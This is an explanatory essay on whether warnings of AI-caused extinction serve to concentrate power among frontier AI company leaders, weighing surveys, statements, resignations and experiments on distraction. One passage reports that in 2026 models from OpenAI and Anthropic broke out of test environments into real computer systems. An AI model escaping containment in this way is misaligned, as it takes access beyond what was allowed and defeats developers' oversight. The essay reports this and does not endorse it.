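# Do extinction warnings about AI concentrate power in the hands of technology leaders?

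## The accusation and the warnings it is about

An extinction warning about artificial intelligence is a public statement that AI could kill humanity or permanently disempower it, a danger specialists call existential risk. Philosophers and a few scientists were issuing such warnings well before AI was a large business. Since 2023, so have people who run or work for frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Companies rarely say that their own product might cause human extinction, and critics with very different politics have offered explanations for why these companies do. The critics all argue that the warnings serve to concentrate power by drawing attention, rule-making and money towards a small group of unelected technology leaders.

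### One sentence in 2023, one resignation in 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, along with the computer scientists who wrote the standard AI textbook, professors at Chinese universities, Bill Gates and a US congressman. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

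The journalist Griffin (2023) made a form of the accusation against the statement on 31 May, within a day of its release. *The real reason companies are warning* described the statement as "something like a reverse marketing campaign", since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Griffin also objected that the comparison with pandemics makes the danger look like a mutating virus, when any dangerous AI would result from companies' choices.

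Other warnings followed, and most had a modest effect. PBS reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months and explained why on the social network X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

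Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two senior colleagues backed him within a day. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on overseeing advanced models, said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Hubinger's number is a personal estimate, not a company forecast, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, and nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event.

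Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared that with two earlier resignations over safety: Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million. Politicians also reacted quickly. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a treaty on superintelligence. Within a week Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all urged a slowdown, and Amodei had offered a plan for pacing, the deliberate slowing of progress in AI capabilities. Some readers were angry, and Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not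 Okay* treated the posts more as a threat than as a warning.

### Who warns

The public warnings sometimes attributed to "the industry" come from at least four groups, which stand to gain or lose different things.

Company leaders such as Altman and Amodei have the most money at stake and the most power to act on what they say. Current and former employees have less of both, though many hold shares. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 staff of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. Academics without company ties, such as Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, sell no models. The rest are campaigners, such as Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A campaigner's livelihood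 may depend on public concern about AI, but not on sales of it. These groups overlap. Hinton, for example, is an emeritus professor who worked at Google until 2023.

The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, relies heavily on this variety of speakers. He argues from surveys, and from the careers of Hinton and Bengio, that researchers outside the companies are as worried as those inside. If so, it seems right that a corporate motive cannot be the whole explanation of the warnings. But a company can benefit from a professor's honest warning as much as from its own, so the variety of speakers is evidence against a plot but doesn't show that companies gain nothing from the warnings.

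### Who objects

Critics of the warnings fall into four main camps, with many people in between. The present-harm camp makes the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI does now. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace one public dispute to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the largest models and other researchers objected that its letter neglected existing damage. They also warn against sorting everyone into two sides. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, restated the distraction argument after Coxon's post, pointing to data centres and AI in war. The antitrust camp worries about who writes the rules. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, accused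 executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Libertarians such as the investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, fear a new regulator. The open-source camp wants to protect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and it produced its own open letter in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Further right, Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, raised the possibility that the warnings are an excuse for global control.

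These people agree on the accusation but on little else. Sacks objects that a licensing agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences, would make developers wait for approval of their models. Present-harm critics want more regulation, but of different things. Antitrust critics would block agreements between rival companies, which are one way to slow AI, and libertarians would block state intervention, which is another. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, would slow the industry by fighting data centres. That would also constrain developers of open-weight models, since they need computing power too. Evidence that the warnings concentrate power would therefore not be enough to choose among these remedies.

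### Which elites, and what kind of power

"Unelected tech elites" is a loose name for the people the critics accuse. In its narrowest sense, it means the founders, chief executives and large investors of frontier AI companies. Stoller extends it to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and takes a strong interest in existential risk. Karpf extends it to the Rationalists, an overlapping online community devoted to clear thinking. Neither group consists mainly of executives.

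Not all technology leaders support the warnings. Silicon Valley executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into a pro-AI super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on American elections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. The two sums aren't comparable, because one is a single person's donation and the other is a pooled fund, but they show that there are unelected elites on both sides. A successful warning might therefore move power from one group of rich people to another without concentrating it any further.

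Power itself comes in several kinds here, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in the others:

- Economic power is control over capital, computing and markets. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and by August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*
- Political power is the ability to get rules made, changed or blocked, through donations, lobbying and access to officials.
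- Power over the agenda is influence over which questions people discuss, and in what terms. The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, has this in mind when he complains that the industry "has been permitted to set the terms of debate".

For a week in September Coxon had a great deal of influence over the agenda and hardly any of the other two. The public's attitude to company leaders is similarly split. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People seem to have adopted the worry without coming to trust the executives who voice it. Even the agenda is not wholly the industry's, since 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried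 more about autonomous AI.

### Three readings of "serve to concentrate power"

On the intent reading, the speakers want power and use the warning to get it. The technology writer Bode argues in *Selling You The End Of The World* that executives hope "to scare lawmakers into passing regulation they get to write". Establishing this requires evidence of the speakers' motives, such as internal documents, private remarks, what they said before they had anything to sell, and how they act when warning is against their interests. The evidence in circulation is often weaker. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. This is hearsay, and Anthropic's communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks replied that Amodei himself had not addressed it. Coxon's case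 is firmer evidence, but it counts against the intent reading. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The effect reading is that the warnings make power more concentrated, whatever anyone's motives. Karpf, for example, grants that the researchers believe what they say but complains that their alarm sets off "yet another cycle of marketing hype". A critic who argues this way has to compare what happened with how rules, investment and market shares would have looked without the warnings. That comparison can only be made indirectly, for example by looking at draft laws from before and after a wave of alarm.

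The function reading, the least familiar, holds that the warnings persist because they benefit the powerful, much as a custom may survive because it suits a ruling class that did not design it. Lennard comes close to this when she writes that, regardless of what the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" for avoiding known harms. But the reading also requires a mechanism by which the benefit keeps the warnings going. For example, companies might hire and fund people with the useful worry, or journalists might quote insiders and ignore outsiders. If such a mechanism is at work, warnings that hurt the companies should fade faster than warnings that help them. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Alexander has published part of a transcript from 2013 in which Amodei, then employed outside technology, debates the danger. Benefits to today's AI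 companies therefore cannot explain why those worries began. Those benefits might still explain why the worries now get so much attention.

Critics move between these readings within a single article, and their opponents often answer the easiest one. Two of Alexander's three main arguments, that outsiders are equally worried and that company heads were worried before they had companies, concern the intent behind the warnings and have little bearing on their effect.

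### The argument in steps

The effect reading is the version that would survive proof that every speaker is sincere. Laid out in full, it runs:

1. Extinction warnings gain public and political attention.
2. That attention shapes rules and the flow of money.
3. Those rules and that money favour a few firms.
4. Power therefore ends up more concentrated than it would have been without the warnings.

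The events of September 2026 are good evidence for step 1, with a qualification. Leike and Sharma had earlier said much the same as Coxon but reached only a small fraction of his audience. Lichtenberg suspects this was because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. The attention is also politically uneven. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 this concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals and stayed flat among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%.

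Critics can support step 2 with events at the European Commission. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* reports that Commission documents from as late as 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of that May's statement in a speech, and moments later she praised voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. The order of events is suggestive, but it does not show that the warning produced the praise.

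The two sides disagree most about step 3. Sacks alleges regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. He says the rules would be so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply. According to Kahn, Amodei responds that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt smaller companies or less capable models. Reading the proposals can settle much of this dispute.

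Step 4 follows from the other three only if nothing pushes the other way. Fear of AI can also hurt the largest companies, for example if it leads to a law like Sanders's pause. Amodei himself says that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running it takes so much computing. If so, concentration would grow even if nobody had mentioned extinction, and only the extra growth caused by the warnings supports the accusation. The chance that every step holds also falls quickly as steps are added. Someone who gives each of the first three steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

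### A useful claim can be true

Even if all four steps hold, the danger could still be real. A vaccine maker profits from warning about a pandemic, but its profits don't affect whether the virus spreads. Griffin wrote in 2023 that the warning's convenience to the companies did not make it untrue.

A speaker's interest affects how far a warning should move a listener. The strength of the warning as evidence is the probability of hearing it if the danger is real, divided by the probability of hearing it if the danger is not. When executives would issue the warning either way, because doing so is in their interest, the ratio is close to 1 and the listener learns almost nothing. The listener should then keep the estimate of the danger that other evidence supports, not lower it. So Karpf can fairly say that the researchers' belief does not oblige the rest of us to share it, but he needs a separate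 argument to show that they are wrong. Lichtenberg borrows from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein the idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so a warning's popularity doesn't show whether it is true either.

Even if the danger is real, the people who warn about it may be serving their own interests. They may propose the remedy that suits them best, use the alarm to win powers that voters would refuse them in calmer times, and keep building the thing they warn about. Coxon believed the risk was real but did not see that as a reason to trust his employers with it. He argued that researchers see the hazard and carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

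## Do the people who warn of extinction believe it?

A person can want power and still believe that AI may kill everyone. But critics who favour the intent reading usually suspect that executives invented the danger or exaggerate it far beyond what they believe. Alexander calls that suspicion "clearly false" for three reasons: experts outside the big companies worry as much as the people inside them, company leaders were worried before they had companies, and a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". The original sources mostly support the first two reasons, though both need correcting, and the third is weak. The first two make it very likely that Amodei and most of the employees who warn believe what they say. Altman's beliefs are harder to judge from his record.

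### Researchers outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence for the first reason is a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* says the respondents had published at top AI venues, and Alexander adds that most were academics. He reports that more than half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...", and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

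The 2023 round was larger and has since passed peer review. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave differently worded extinction questions to randomly chosen groups among 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Because the results vary this much with the question, "more than half" in 2024 is weak evidence that worry had grown.

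One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similar loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought machines that outdo people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

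People who fear AI may be keener than others to answer a survey about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. Grace defends her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers she invited took part. Her invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and she paid respondents so that people with little interest in the subject would also answer. Her best check uses the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part because of a fixation on extinction. By contrast, the self-selected audience of a public event at Harvard had a median in the 40–60% band when asked almost the same question.

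Grace reports only that industry and academia both had medians of at least 5% in 2023. That is consistent with Alexander's claim that the two groups are equally concerned, but doesn't establish it, because the medians could still differ. "Industry" at an AI conference also includes many firms that are nowhere near the frontier.

A smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), did find a gap between academics and company researchers. It interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the academics were more sceptical of explosive progress, which many extinction scenarios depend on. With a sample of 25, this is only a hint that academics are less concerned than company researchers.

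The survey most at odds with Alexander's picture asked about priorities instead of probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. An open question asked what one thing most worried respondents about AI. Only 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 3.9% for the concentration of power. In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

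This survey is less likely than Grace's to represent the field. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed responses from about 4% of the people they invited, the figure Grace uses when she compares the two surveys.

Still, both sets of results can be right. Someone may put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Other experts' concerns are just as scattered. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their three greatest concerns for the years to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular answer, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, which came second. So Alexander is right that the belief that AI could end humanity is common outside the companies, among researchers with no commercial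 stake in AI, but few of them make it their chief worry. A critic can still ask why the best-known executives stress this danger above the others.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI. This counts against the view that the industry as a whole promotes fear. All these figures are old by the standards of AI. In a newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

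Alexander also relies on famous names, but carelessly. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, shortly after mentioning that Hinton quit his job at Google in 2023. Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he believes his warnings, but he was not an outsider. Bengio is a better example of one. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, quotes him in 2023 putting the chance of catastrophe at around 20% and asking people to argue him out of it, "because I'll be so much happier". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried. He is the only one of the three who now runs an AI company, which Alexander values at $3 billion.

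### What company leaders said earlier

Amodei debated strategy for dealing with the danger from AI with Yudkowsky and others before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The transcript, dated 27 October 2013, runs to 62 pages. Taking part in a debate of that length shows that he took the subject seriously, but not how likely he thought disaster was.

Amodei was more specific in 2017, when he was an employee of OpenAI. In an interview with the podcast *80,000 Hours*, which Alexander quotes at length, he said he mainly worked on safety. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to get ahead, and he hoped to prevent it by getting them to cooperate. He asked about the organisations that would join the race later, "Can we make them cooperate as well?"

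That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed to the company's executives a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. He later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to other questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This account relies on Hedley's memory of a meeting, but the interview is public and dated. The idea behind Amodei's 2026 plan for pacing is several years older than Anthropic, so it is hard to believe that he thought it up to help sell shares, though an idea that began honestly may since have become profitable.

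In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said AI would probably destroy the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

Altman's two remarks are weaker evidence of sincerity than Amodei's, though. He already invested in start-ups for a living, and by June he was helping to found OpenAI, so a cynic can treat both remarks as groundwork for OpenAI. His tone has also shifted with his position. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and his essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024) did not mention extinction. By September 2026 he was urging a slowdown. He may have changed his mind twice as the technology developed. Karpf's less generous explanation is that Altman, Musk and even Amodei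 will say whatever serves their immediate interest.

Amodei softened his emphasis too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", a somewhat broader outcome than extinction. Yet most of his best-known essay of 2024, the roughly 14,000-word *Machines of Loving Grace*, is about how good the future could be.

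Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he heard the same people express fear in private. If the warnings were a marketing ploy, executives should sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, but he worked at two of the companies and was attacking both when he wrote this.

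### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Anyone can say that AI might cause extinction, so the warnings of people who gave something up deserve extra weight. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although by Alexander's account the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then started a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano, who had been Amodei's colleague on OpenAI's safety team, left in 2021 to found a non-profit for alignment research. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". Hinton gave up his post at Google to speak about the danger, though at 75 he sacrificed less than a researcher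 in mid-career would have.

Critics think these sacrifices are smaller than they look. Karpf predicted that Coxon would have another well-paid job, this time in AI safety, within about a week. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complains that such people speak up only "after years of making a ton of money". Both have a point, because the size of a sacrifice depends on the difference between what somebody gave up and what they could expect to get instead, and that difference may not hurt much if they are already rich. But neither critic is really accusing the employees of lying. Bode writes that they "got spooked by their own card tricks", which accuses them of foolishness and implies that they believe their own warnings.

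Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much it matters whether speakers lose something by warning. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a listener starts out thinking a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. Sincere speakers warn 80% of the time, and cynics, who find warnings useful, 40% of the time. Of 50 sincere speakers and 50 cynics, 40 and 20 respectively would warn, so 67% of those warning would be sincere. Now suppose that warning means losing a job and a fortune, and that only 5% of cynics would do it, while sincere speakers warn as often as before. Then 40 sincere speakers and an average of 2.5 cynics would warn, so 94% of those warning would be sincere.

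| Kind of warning | Sincere speakers who give it | Cynics who give it | Chance that someone who gives it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Costly | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| Costly, and most sincere people stay quiet too | 20% | 5% | 80% |

The last row allows for something the second understates, which is that a sacrifice large enough to deter cynics will also deter many honest people, especially those with large financial commitments. A warning that requires a sacrifice is still better evidence of belief than one that doesn't, because the sacrifice deters cynics more than honest people.

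Kokotajlo's refusal belongs somewhere in the lower two rows. The July 2026 statement by company staff, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), belongs nearer the top row. Signing it was fairly safe because the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. But the starting figure of 50% is probably too low for an ordinary employee. Hundreds of researchers with no stake in the frontier companies gave estimates of 10% or more to Grace, so an employee who says the same is expressing a fairly common opinion that needs no special explanation.

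### Would a plot make sense?

Alexander's third reason is that a scheme to frighten the public would be stupid. A company that tells voters its product may kill them does invite them to ban it, or at least to back something like Sanders's pause. But that doesn't rule out such a scheme, because executives often misjudge their interests.

Most famous technology leaders have played down the fear of extinction. If that fear were good for the whole business, more of them would spread it. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of most of the chips that train large models,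 has perhaps gained more from the AI boom than anyone. He told the *New Yorker* the same year that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

Zuckerberg seems to have seen extinction talk as a threat to his business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by expanding into AI.

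These men have interests of their own. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Meta has released open-weight models that strict safety rules might restrict. Reassurance is as convenient for them as a warning could be for Anthropic. Their statements are strong evidence against the idea that "Big Tech" as a whole profits from fear, but weak evidence against the narrower suspicion that two or three frontier AI companies do. Altman's calmer years are more relevant to that suspicion, because he runs one of the companies that should have gained. If extinction talk was a sales technique, he stopped using it while OpenAI was growing fast. A fuller test of motive would compare the warnings with the companies' lobbying.

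### Sincere people can still be wrong

Karpf doesn't doubt the insiders' honesty, but he calls them "ideologues" rather than impartial experts. He says nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, whose members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. Their careers, fortunes and love lives are tied to that community, so they would have a lot to lose by changing their minds.

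If jobs in AI safety mostly attract people who already fear AI, then the fear among a thousand safety researchers is mostly a result of who applied. Their fear is real, but it doesn't amount to a thousand separate judgements of the danger. Some of the supposedly independent voices also developed their worries alongside people who now lead AI companies. In the 2017 interview, Amodei described OpenAI's safety team as himself and Christiano. Nine years later, Alexander counts Amodei among the company leaders and Christiano among the people who have left, though the two had worked on these worries together.

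Karpf overstates the point, though, because a closed circle of friends in California can't explain Grace's survey results. The respondents were conference authors from around the world, and those who had barely considered the subject had the same median answer as the rest.

Motivated reasoning, the habit of arguing oneself into a welcome conclusion, doesn't explain the fear of extinction well, at least for someone like Amodei, who had nothing to sell in 2013. It better explains a second belief that often accompanies the fear. Karpf writes that each of the leaders has convinced himself that the fate of humanity depends on his own company building superintelligence first. That belief justifies the salary, the shares and the next model on grounds of safety. A leader could therefore be honest about the danger and still be fooling himself about the remedy, and evidence that he is sincere would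 not reveal this.

The most obvious objection is that these people keep building AI, and that does count against their sincerity. To continue the invented example, suppose that every cynic keeps building, but half of the sincere speakers leave. A listener who had reached 67% after a warning that was easy to give should drop back to 50%, where they began, on seeing the speaker return to work.

Staying at an AI company is far from proof that a leader's warnings are insincere, because a sincere person can have a reason to stay. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies and countries alike are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their progress. Suppose a leader puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if a careless rival reaches superintelligence first and at 15% if his own, more careful company does. If those are the only two possibilities, he should build, even though a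 15% chance of catastrophe is appalling.

The reasoning is valid, but it depends on two judgements that the leader is badly placed to make. The first is that his company won't speed up the race by joining it. If the extra competitor makes everyone hurry and raises the risk to 25% whoever wins, he should have stayed out. The second is that his company is the safest. Several leaders of rival companies believe this about their own, and at most one of them can be right.

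## Do extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms?

A sincere warning can draw attention away from other concerns as easily as a cynical one. Researchers have tested part of this distraction argument directly, which is rare in this dispute, and found little sign that extinction headlines make people worry less about the harms AI does now. The evidence on newspapers, legislatures and funders is thinner. Most of it also counts against the argument, though the evidence on funding is less clear.

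### The argument as its holders put it

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Price (2024) quotes its main complaints in *Big bang, low bar*. The editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

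In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, compared AI executives with the executives of several American cigarette companies who met in December 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking. The cigarette executives decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. AlgorithmWatch argues that AI executives protect themselves in a new way, by talking up a danger that nobody can yet observe. In its view, this makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and makes the companies look like the only ones able to control what they have built.

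AlgorithmWatch remarks that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. If self-interested industries normally play down danger, an AI industry that advertises it may have found a cunning strategy, or it may have motives other than self-interest. Some technology companies also still play down the risks of their products. In a March 2026 trial over addictive design, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products.

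Lennard's argument, from September 2026, relies more on timing. She finds it suspicious that executives called for a slowdown just as people from different parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But Lichtenberg suspects that this hostility made the public ready to listen to Coxon. If so, concern about present harms drew attention to the extinction warning.

The left is divided over extinction warnings. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Leigh Phillips objects to left-wingers who dismiss the alarm as "criti-hype", or criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps AI companies. A week later, in the same magazine's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe to see the damage.

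### What the argument assumes

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the distraction argument from two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates, where they argue for self-regulation.
- Companies get to frame public discussion around future risks.
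- Politicians concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harms AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt both.

They accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction warnings, because its success could have produced both the investment and the fear. Technology executives also had money and access long before anyone discussed extinction, and tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates while denying risks.

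The objection about framing rests on how companies behave. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate images, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI complained that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees telling regulators about safety risks, a practice that would be surprising if the company were trying to spread alarm. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

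They respond to the second premise by arguing that attention isn't a fixed quantity, and that worry about one danger from AI can make people more alert to others. They concede that extinction talk could cause "some" distraction, for example when a method that reduces bias, such as cleaning the training data, does nothing about existential risk.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and campaigns on existential risk. His affiliation is a reason to check where the paper's objections are generous to the warnings, though not to ignore them. Even if ChatGPT explains most of the investment boom, the warnings may still have added to it. Critics also don't need to show all four effects, since one would be enough for a narrower argument. Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction claims "largely unsupported", which seems fair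 given the evidence critics had offered. That doesn't settle whether distraction happens, which can be measured.

### Three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and preregistered their hypotheses and methods. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

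Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

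Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated only "capability", meaning how far AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question mixed up "likelihood" (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and "impact" (how much it would matter if it happened), so they measured those two separately in Study 2 and all three in Study 3.

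The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of immediate harms. The table compares those ratings with the control group's. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses at once.

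| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

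Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first is statistically significant. The exception is the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value for this fall was 0.051, too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to dismiss. Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But it included no Britons, so British readers may have reacted differently.

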